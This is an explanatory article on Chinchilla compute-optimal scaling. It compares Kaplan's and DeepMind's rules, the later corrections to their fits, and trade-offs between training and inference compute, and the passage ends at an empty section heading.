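# Chinchilla scaling: DeepMind's 2022 law for splitting training compute between model size and data

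## How to split a training budget: Kaplan's answer and DeepMind's revision

Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers at DeepMind published the rule in March 2022, and it is named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test it. Under the rule, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows, at roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had published a rule that put most of any extra computing into bigger models. Several of the largest models of the period broadly followed that rule.

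### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The loss, L, measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Lower loss is better, but even a perfect predictor could not reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest possible loss is called the irreducible loss, E.

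Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. A simple estimate of it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI paper behind the earlier rule. To process one token, a standard transformer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. Over D tokens the total is

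C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The estimate leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text the model attends to at once. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares the estimate with a full count of operations for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 1% lower and 10% higher than the estimate.

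Fixing C also fixes the product of N and D, so doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. A budget of 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model of 1 billion parameters on about 167 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on about 17 billion.

The goal is to choose the N and D that minimize L while keeping 6ND equal to C. A very small model runs out of capacity however much text it gets, and a very large one uses up the compute budget when its training has hardly begun. A plot of loss against model size for runs that all use the same compute, called an iso-FLOP curve, is therefore U-shaped. The model at the lowest point is compute-optimal.

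A lab planning a large run needs to know where that bottom lies at a budget it has never tried, and it usually gets only one attempt at that budget. So it trains small models, finds the best size at each small budget, and extrapolates. Both teams assumed that the best size follows a power law, N ∝ C^a. Since N times D is proportional to C, the best D must then grow as C^(1−a), and the whole disagreement comes down to the value of one number, the size exponent a. (It is easy to confuse with another exponent in the same literature, for how fast the loss itself falls as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists published values of both.)

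### Kaplan's rule and the models that followed it

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which leaves an exponent of 0.27 for data. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore has about 5.4 times the parameters and trains on about 1.9 times the tokens. Kaplan's team rounded these to five and two, while Hoffmann and colleagues give them as 5.5 and 1.8.

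Kaplan and colleagues based the number on the argument that large models learn more from each token, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." In the OpenAI runs, bigger models needed less text to reach any given loss, so the way to reach a low loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop early, at a loss about 10% above its final value. They calculated that, compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this took 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

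They also noticed that their rule could not hold forever. Under it, training text grows so slowly with compute that the predicted loss eventually falls below the minimum their separate data law allows for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and considered that far off. Gopher, a model DeepMind described at the end of 2021, already came close to that estimate, using about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

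Gopher was one of several very large models from those years that were trained on about 300 billion tokens or fewer. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, say Kaplan's rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several of its successors. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
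|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The labs did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the rule into plain FLOP, as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. At Gopher's budget, this gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. The conversion is debatable, because Kaplan and colleagues stated their rule in terms of an adjusted compute figure, and the DeepMind team's reading gives models about 40% smaller. On either reading, Gopher, at 280 billion parameters, was much smaller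 than the rule implied.

### DeepMind's revision and the Chinchilla test

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the size exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of one half, the optimal model for ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the parameters and trains on about 3.2 times the tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays constant, at about 20 in DeepMind's data.

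That figure of 20 depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because some tokenizers make longer tokens than others. According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), which tested different token lengths, the best parameter count grows in proportion to the bytes of text, not to the number of tokens. The 20 therefore needs adjusting for a tokenizer whose tokens are much longer or shorter than DeepMind's.

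The two rules recommend similar model sizes for small runs. Comparing the conversion above with 20 tokens per parameter shows that they agree at around 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the budget for a model of several hundred million to about a billion parameters. Beyond that, the ratio between the recommended sizes grows by a factor of 1.7 with each tenfold increase in compute. At Gopher's budget, DeepMind's estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

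So the team built one, called Chinchilla. It has 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, between four and five times as many. The two training runs used about the same amount of compute: the 6ND estimate for Chinchilla is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, while estimates for Gopher range from 5.0 to 6.3 × 10²³ depending on the method. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of language and reasoning tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, with Chinchilla behind on only four tasks. The gain was more than ten points on a difficult reading-comprehension test but only 1.6 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. These scores are long out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they are still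 a useful comparison of two models trained with the same compute budget.

Other factors may explain part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher. More training text means a greater chance that some of the test material was in it, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that this may inflate Chinchilla's scores on tests of plain text prediction, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. Chinchilla was also trained with a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. It used AdamW, while Gopher used Adam. It kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, used a slightly different tokenizer that shared 94% of its tokens with Gopher's, and had a slightly different mix of training text. In the team's own side experiments, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW beat Adam, so some of Chinchilla's lead presumably comes from the optimiser. Nobody trained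 a 70-billion-parameter model with Gopher's exact recipe to find out how much, and there were only two runs at this scale.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gets less attention, but it isolates the split between model size and training text in a way the Gopher comparison does not. At 10²¹ FLOP, DeepMind's rule gave a best size of 2.86 billion parameters and Kaplan's gave 4.68 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. However, the budget was several hundred times smaller than Gopher's, and at that scale the sizes given by the two rules differ by less than a factor of two.

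### Why Kaplan's exponent came out too high

Kaplan's team had measured the exponent as 0.73, and DeepMind's team got 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came partly from the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. It typically climbs from near zero over the first steps (the warmup), then shrinks slowly until the run ends (the decay), which lowers the final loss. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every run, with a decay stretched over about 130 billion tokens, and used losses from partway through as the results for shorter runs. At 10 billion tokens the learning rate on such a schedule has hardly dropped, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they should have, and the DeepMind team thought it helped tilt the trend toward larger models. They also pointed out that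 many of Kaplan's runs used models of under 100 million parameters, while DeepMind's data showed a slight curve that makes trends from very small models a poor guide to large ones.

This explanation was plausible, but the evidence for it was weak. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a mismatched learning-rate decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between model size and data.

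Porian and colleagues tested this by rebuilding Kaplan's experiment and then correcting it one piece at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. The rebuilt experiment starts from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. Kaplan's published figure of 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed per update.

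| Setup (each row adds a change) | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned by size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

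The first repair is to count the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team left out of both N and C. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which takes substantial computation. Leaving it out excludes about 8% of the largest model in the rebuilt experiment, but 93% of the smallest. On a logarithmic plot of size against compute, cutting N and C by the same factor moves a point down and to the left along a line of slope one. Because the smallest models move furthest, a trend with a slope of one half becomes steeper.

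Porian's team next changed the warmup. Every Kaplan run began with 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. A small model on a small budget may need no more text than that, so it either finished while still warming up or had to train past its best stopping point to complete the warmup. This made the best token counts for small budgets look too high. Token counts therefore seemed to grow little as budgets rose, and nearly all the growth appeared in model size. Porian's team set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters, which lowered the exponent by another 0.10.

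They then tested DeepMind's explanation directly by giving every run its own learning-rate decay, timed to finish when the run did. The exponent fell from 0.602 to 0.571. This shift is small, since the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates just touch at 0.59, and most of the remaining gap persisted.

The last repair dealt with batch size. With about half a million tokens in every batch, a small model on its best budget got only a few hundred updates. The team chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with an AdamW setting that controls how long it averages over past updates, and went back to a constant learning rate. The exponent was 0.497. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, the fit gives a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size. This run reproduced Hoffmann and colleagues' result best, without the learning-rate decay they had thought essential. Decay still lowers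 the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so this evidence doesn't justify dropping it from a real training run.

The share credited to each step is uncertain because the repairs interact, and a different order might change the shares. The tuning also used runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour the answer it produced. Porian and colleagues checked for this and think the effect is slight. The OpenWebText2 column supports them, since they reused the RefinedWeb settings there without retuning.

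Also in June 2024, Pearce and Song reached a simpler explanation, mostly with algebra, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They assumed DeepMind's law was true and asked what a team would measure if it counted parameters as Kaplan did and used models as small as Kaplan's.

Kaplan's N excludes the embeddings, the table that gives each vocabulary token a list of numbers. The table grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width, since wider models are usually deeper too. Total size is therefore the non-embedding count plus a constant times the cube root of that count. Pearce and Song estimated the constant at about 47,500 from the list of DeepMind's models. The table makes up half of a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, but well under 1% of a model the size of GPT-3.

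They put this relation into the loss formula that DeepMind had fitted to its runs, simulated training for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent came out at 0.74, or 0.78 with corrected constants that the research group Epoch AI had published that spring. So DeepMind's law, measured Kaplan's way, gives an exponent very close to Kaplan's. The true relation in non-embedding parameters is a curve, but over a limited range of small models it can look like a straight line.

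As a check, Pearce and Song then trained five models, none above 5 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out embeddings gave 0.74. Kaplan's team had used a single learning-rate decay per model, while DeepMind had used several of different lengths. Switching from the first method to the second raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, though Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall. Picking the best learning rate for each model had a larger effect, lowering the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49.

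The two papers agree more than their terms suggest. One points to the omission of embeddings and the other to the omission of the last layer, but the two tables have the same dimensions, and Kaplan's models appear to have used a single table for both jobs. Looking up an embedding takes almost no arithmetic, whereas using the table to score the vocabulary takes a lot, so Porian's description is more exact about compute. Both papers rank this omission first among the causes, and both find that matching the decay to the length of the run makes little difference. That finding rules out the learning-rate schedule as a major cause only if Hoffmann and colleagues meant just the decay. Warmup is also part of a schedule, and it mattered a good deal in Porian's experiment. But the DeepMind team's supporting experiment varied only the decay, and later researchers mostly took them to mean that.

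The papers disagree about how much the counting error explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to it. In Porian's sequence it accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34, and warmup accounts for 0.10. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, since Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected 0.73, not the raw 0.88. That doesn't settle the question, because Porian's team also reproduced the corrected figure, getting 0.717, by reintroducing both the uncounted layer and the long warmup. They did not report that test with the layer alone. The warmup probably explains a share of the gap that Pearce and Song could not detect with their algebra.

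Later work supports the counting explanation. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the Kaplan–DeepMind discrepancy in two-layer transformers by including or excluding the embedding parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts of DeepMind's models and refitted the law each time. When they multiplied every count by the same factor, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed constant across compute budgets. When they subtracted a fixed number from every count, which is roughly what leaving out embeddings does, the ratio fell as compute grew, as it does under Kaplan's rule.

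## Estimating the best split: three methods and their errors

A lab needs more than a size exponent of about one half to decide how big its next model should be. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated actual sizes in three ways, which later papers call Approaches 1, 2 and 3. Approach 1 reads the best runs off the training curves and gives a size exponent of 0.50. Approach 2 fits parabolas to iso-FLOP curves and gives 0.49, and Approach 3 fits a formula to all the final losses and gives 0.46. Small differences in the exponent lead to estimates that diverge quickly with extrapolation. For a compute-optimal model of one trillion parameters, the three approaches give about 21, 27 and 94 trillion training tokens, respectively.

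### Reading the best runs off the training curves

For Approach 1, the DeepMind team trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, using four runs for each size. The longest of the four used 16 times as many tokens as the shortest, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten by the planned end of each run. The team then plotted loss against compute for every run. The lower edge of these curves, or envelope, shows the lowest loss that any run reached with a given amount of compute. The team read the model size and token count off this edge at 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law relating each of the two quantities to compute.

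Most points on a training curve were recorded before the run finished, and the DeepMind team had criticised Kaplan's team for using such points. This did little harm here, because every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of its run. But it also means that the 1,500 readings come from at most four runs per model size, so many are nearly identical. The team's range for the exponent, 0.488 to 0.502, is therefore probably too narrow.

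The envelope also bends. The team fitted lines to its first, middle and last thirds separately and got three different results, and the fits to larger runs predicted smaller optimal models at high budgets. The published exponent does not account for the bend, and the team warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models.

### Fitting a formula to the loss

Approach 3 uses the final losses of all the runs at once. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that loss depends on size and data like this:

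L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

The best split follows with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, D equals C/(6N), and substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6/C)^β × N^β

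As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(1−a),

where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If β is large, the data term shrinks quickly as tokens are added, so more of any extra compute should go into model size. The number of tokens per parameter, D/N, scales with compute as C^(1−2a), so it is constant only if a is exactly one half, which requires α to equal β. Otherwise, a given ratio, such as 20, is optimal only at a particular compute budget.

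At Gopher's compute budget, DeepMind's fit put the best model size at 40 billion parameters, while the other two approaches gave between 60 and 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the bend in the envelope and to a fitting rule that gives outlying runs less weight and in practice favoured the larger runs.

The main cause was a mistake in the fitting. For Epoch AI's replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed data on 240 of DeepMind's runs from a scatter plot in the original paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour, which is accurate to about 0.01. Refitting the same formula to these points gave quite different constants.

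They found three problems. First, DeepMind's optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit, because the team had averaged the error over runs instead of summing it, and the smaller value triggered the stopping rule. One of the lead DeepMind authors confirmed this.

Second, the paper rounds the constants too much. It prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

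Third, the paper gives a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. Early stopping explains this too. The DeepMind team estimated the uncertainty by refitting random subsets of the runs, and each refit stopped before its constants moved far from their starting values.

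The table shows what each set of constants implies at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, DeepMind's figure for Gopher's budget.

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | a | Best size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.452 | 32 billion | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.456 | 40 billion | 59 |
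| Epoch AI's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.513 | 72 billion | 18 |

The last row is calculated from C/6 = 9.6 × 10²² and the refit's constants, G = 0.1196 and a = 0.5126. N is therefore 0.1196 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126, or about 72 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10²² by N gives 1.33 trillion tokens, which is 18 per parameter. DeepMind's printed constants give 93 tokens per parameter instead, a ratio that none of its own methods supports at that budget.

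The refit agrees with the other two approaches and with the size DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. This is good evidence for a ratio near 20 tokens per parameter at that scale, but much weaker evidence at larger scales. The standard error on a is about 0.02, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, the fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40. They also left out five runs with very little text for their model size, which the formula fits badly. Including them raises the best ratio to about 26.

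Schaeffer and colleagues checked another input, the parameter counts. They recalculated the size of each DeepMind model from its listed dimensions, and all 50 results differed from the paper's figures, by as much as 15.2%. Assuming five weight matrices per attention layer instead of the usual four removes most of the gap, though it isn't clear why the models would have five. The fitted constants didn't change meaningfully whether they used the paper's counts, the recalculated counts, or a third set based on five matrices, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. The refit is therefore robust to errors of this kind, provided the formula is right.

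### What a wrong split costs

The original fit was off by a factor of three in tokens per parameter, but following it would have raised the loss only slightly. According to the refit, a 72-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's budget reaches a loss of 1.974, and a 40-billion-parameter model reaches 1.978. The difference is small because an iso-FLOP curve is nearly flat around its minimum, where the benefit of more parameters almost cancels the harm from fewer tokens.

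The refit predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, with its 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and 1.97 for Chinchilla. This small gap corresponds to a large difference in compute, because 1.82 of each figure is irreducible and the rest shrinks slowly, roughly as compute to the power −0.18 when the split is right. By these estimates, a well-split run could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, while choosing 40 billion parameters instead of 72 billion would have wasted about 11% of the compute.

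The flatness also makes the best ratio hard to measure. The losses on either side of the minimum differ by a few thousandths, so a little noise or a slightly wrong curve can move the estimated minimum a long way.

### Parabolas and Meta's Llama 3

Approach 2 directly estimates which model size gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The DeepMind team chose nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained a range of model sizes at each, up to 16 billion parameters, with the learning-rate decay matched to the length of each run. They plotted final loss against the logarithm of model size and fitted a parabola to each budget's points. The lowest point of the parabola gives the best size for that budget, and a power law fitted to the nine best sizes gives the exponent. They repeated this on two other datasets and got exponents of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code.

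This is probably the most popular of the three methods, since it needs no difficult optimisation. But it is biased, as Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in detail in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. If the loss formula is right, an iso-FLOP curve falls at a rate set by α on the small-model side and rises at a rate set by β on the other, rather than following a parabola. When the two exponents differ, one side is steeper, and the fitted parabola's lowest point shifts toward the gentler side.

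Fitting parabolas causes a small error for DeepMind's published constants. Czech and colleagues used those constants to generate noise-free losses, then fitted parabolas to the losses. When model sizes ranged from half to double the true optimum, the method underestimated the best token count by 0.3%. When they ranged from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times it, the error was 5.1%. When α was three times β, the same wide range gave an error of 23%.

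Badly centred samples can cause larger errors. A team has to guess where the minimum lies before choosing which model sizes to train. If the guess is off by the same factor at every compute budget, the estimated optimal sizes are all off by a constant factor. If the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the estimated exponent is wrong, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated.

Meta's Llama 3 is the largest example by training compute. Meta ran an iso-FLOP study with budgets up to about 10²² FLOP and extrapolated the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget for its 2024 flagship. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

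Czech and colleagues read the individual runs off Meta's published plot and fitted them with both the parabolas and the formula. The parabolas overestimated the best token count by about 60% compared with the formula. With compute fixed, the parameter count falls in proportion as the token count rises, so tokens per parameter increase with the square of the token count. Dividing 41 tokens per parameter by 1.6 squared gives about 16, or roughly 640 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens.

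Meta's two exponents are nearly equal, so lopsided curves explain hardly any of the error. Most of it came from off-centre samples and from budgets where the curve barely bent. After Czech and colleagues removed those points, the two methods gave almost the same result.

They estimate the cost at 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. That is a small cost given that the ratio was wrong by a factor of 2.5, and Meta also got a model that is more than a third smaller and cheaper to run.

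The comparison assumes the formula fit is correct, but that fit is less stable than it sounds. When Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to the DeepMind runs below 10²¹ FLOP, they got a size exponent of 0.557 using the logarithm of the loss and 0.567 using the loss itself. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.513 from a slightly larger set of the same points. Czech and colleagues still recommend the formula over parabolas, and in their simulations it was more precise even when the parabolas had no bias. They also make the formula easier to fit by searching over two numbers, α and β, instead of five, since E, A and B can be found by solving linear equations once α and β are fixed.

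### Do size and data act separately?

Under DeepMind's formula, doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Skaling*, a Meta paper published in August, using 404 public training runs known as the Farseer data, with models from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. They estimated the slope of the loss surface directly from the runs and found that larger models gain more from extra text than smaller ones.

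To allow for this, they raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as DeepMind's. The fitted value of k was 0.41 on the Farseer runs and 0.31 on a grid of 134 runs that Meta trained itself. The new formula also better predicted runs that were left out of the fit. On the Farseer data, the average error for models larger than any in the fit fell from 1.48% to 0.47%.

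The extra power changes the fitted constants in the equation for the best split, but not the equation itself. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepMind's formula, fitted to the Farseer runs, gives about 380 tokens per parameter. The Skaling formula gives between 20 and 40, and so do two estimates made without any formula.

That budget is almost 5,000 times the largest in the Farseer grid, so neither number is very reliable. But the two formulas already disagree by a factor of three or more at the top of the grid, where there are data. Following both trends back to that point gives about 300 tokens per parameter for DeepMind's formula and 50 to 100 for Skaling.

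This doesn't refute the Chinchilla result. On DeepMind's own runs, Videau and colleagues got a k of 0.77, much closer to 1, and their formula predicted held-out losses about as well as the original. They think differences in training recipe may partly explain why some datasets show a stronger interaction. They also didn't find a new rule to replace the old one, since the best ratio falls with compute on the Farseer runs but rises on Meta's own grid.

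### How the training text changes the ratio

The exponents also vary with the training text. Czech and colleagues list three that the Chinese lab DeepSeek measured with iso-FLOP curves: 0.450 on an early version of its data, 0.524 on a later version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek concluded that the best split uses fewer tokens per parameter when the text is better.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found something closer to the opposite. They trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of the same web text, each filtered or rewritten differently. In one comparison of five versions, the size exponent was 0.48 for the least filtered and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the other four, so the more heavily filtered text needed more tokens per parameter at large budgets. At Llama 3's budget, the best ratios of tokens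 to parameters differed by a factor of up to 182.

That factor is probably too high. The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the factor rests on a long extrapolation. Several of the fits also put the irreducible loss, E, between 0.05 and 0.5, which would make text almost perfectly predictable. Videau and colleagues found a similarly implausible E in one of their fits and explained that E can trade off against the other constants when no run's loss comes close to it. The two studies show that a ratio measured on one dataset may not apply to another, but they don't settle whether better text raises or lowers it.

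### Checking a quoted ratio

An "optimal" ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which compute budget it is for and how far that budget lies beyond the largest run in the fit. Over the distance Meta extrapolated for Llama 3, an error of 0.05 in the size exponent changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.3, so a ratio quoted that far out means little without an uncertainty range.

If an estimate of the best split comes from fitting parabolas, the plot should show curves that clearly bend, with their lowest points near the middle of the sampled model sizes at every compute budget. If it comes from fitting the loss formula, the exponents need at least four decimal places, and an irreducible loss close to zero is a warning sign. The estimate is much more credible if a second method gives a similar answer on the same runs.

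The ratio should also come from models with a similar tokenizer and mix of text to the model it will be used for, and parameters should be counted the same way for both, with embeddings included. If any of these differ, a few small iso-FLOP curves on the lab's own data are a better guide than a ratio from someone else's paper.

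## Choosing the size of a model that will be heavily used

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. Every token that a deployed model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size takes half as much compute to run. A lab that expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by choosing a smaller model and training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Researchers call this overtraining, though the term doesn't mean that the extra training makes the model worse.

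### The break-even calculation

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned DeepMind's problem around. (Sardana and Frankle, at the software company Databricks, had posted a first version in 2023.) Instead of fixing the compute budget, the Databricks team fixed the loss and looked for the smallest total of training and inference compute:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

Here S is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting both prompts and answers.

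Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974 with Epoch AI's refitted constants. Of this, 0.1567 is reducible, with 0.0815 from the model's limited size and 0.0752 from its limited training text. A model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, has a size term of 0.1037. To match Chinchilla's loss, it must reduce its data term to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter.

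Training this smaller model takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30% more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³. But it then uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for each token served, so it saves compute overall once it has served about 2.5 trillion tokens (the extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP divided by 70 billion).

Breaking even against Chinchilla doesn't make 35 billion the best size. The calculus behind the compute-optimal split gives the condition for the lowest total:

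αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β

When S is zero, this condition is the same as the earlier one. As S grows, the best model has fewer parameters and trains on more text, so its size term is larger and its data term is smaller. The table shows both calculations for four models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Break-even, tokens served | Tokens served at which this size is best |
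|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.00 | – | 0.1 trillion |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 1.30 | 2.5 trillion | 9.4 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 811 | 3.3 | 14 trillion | 141 trillion |

If it serves 9.4 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses 25% less compute over its lifetime than Chinchilla would. The first cuts in size add little training compute, but later ones add a great deal. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone is more than 0.1567, so the formula predicts that no amount of text would be enough to match Chinchilla's loss.

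Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. A model generates text one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training and reading prompts both run at 50% of a chip's peak speed, and that generation runs at 1%. For two trillion tokens served, they found that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model needs only 1.3% more compute than the best alternative, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

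That 1% looks too low for a busy service. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope guessed that generation is around 30% as efficient as training. At that efficiency, the 35-billion-parameter model would break even after about 760 billion tokens.

The lab also has to predict S before training. Pope noted that a new model may not be competitive and may be discarded, so a lab should plan for somewhat less use than it hopes for.

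### How far the gains continue

Most of DeepMind's runs used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so the last row of the table is far outside the data used to fit the constants. To test longer training, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on web text and code, without repeating any text. They trained the smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. Loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading kept rising.

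But longer training helped less than DeepMind's formula predicted when the team fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. Part of this error may come from a poor fit. Those runs gave an irreducible loss of only 0.17, compared with 1.45 for all 47 runs, and a value that low makes the formula predict that loss will keep falling. Even the fit to all the runs was inaccurate for the smallest model's longest runs, so break-even points at thousands of tokens per parameter are rough estimates.

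Harm de Vries had suggested in 2023 that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, however long it trained. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for this, because loss never levelled off. But there could still be a limit, since a model's loss can keep falling without ever reaching the target. Under the formula, this would happen to any model smaller than about 15% of Chinchilla's size in the example above.

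### Released models and active parameters

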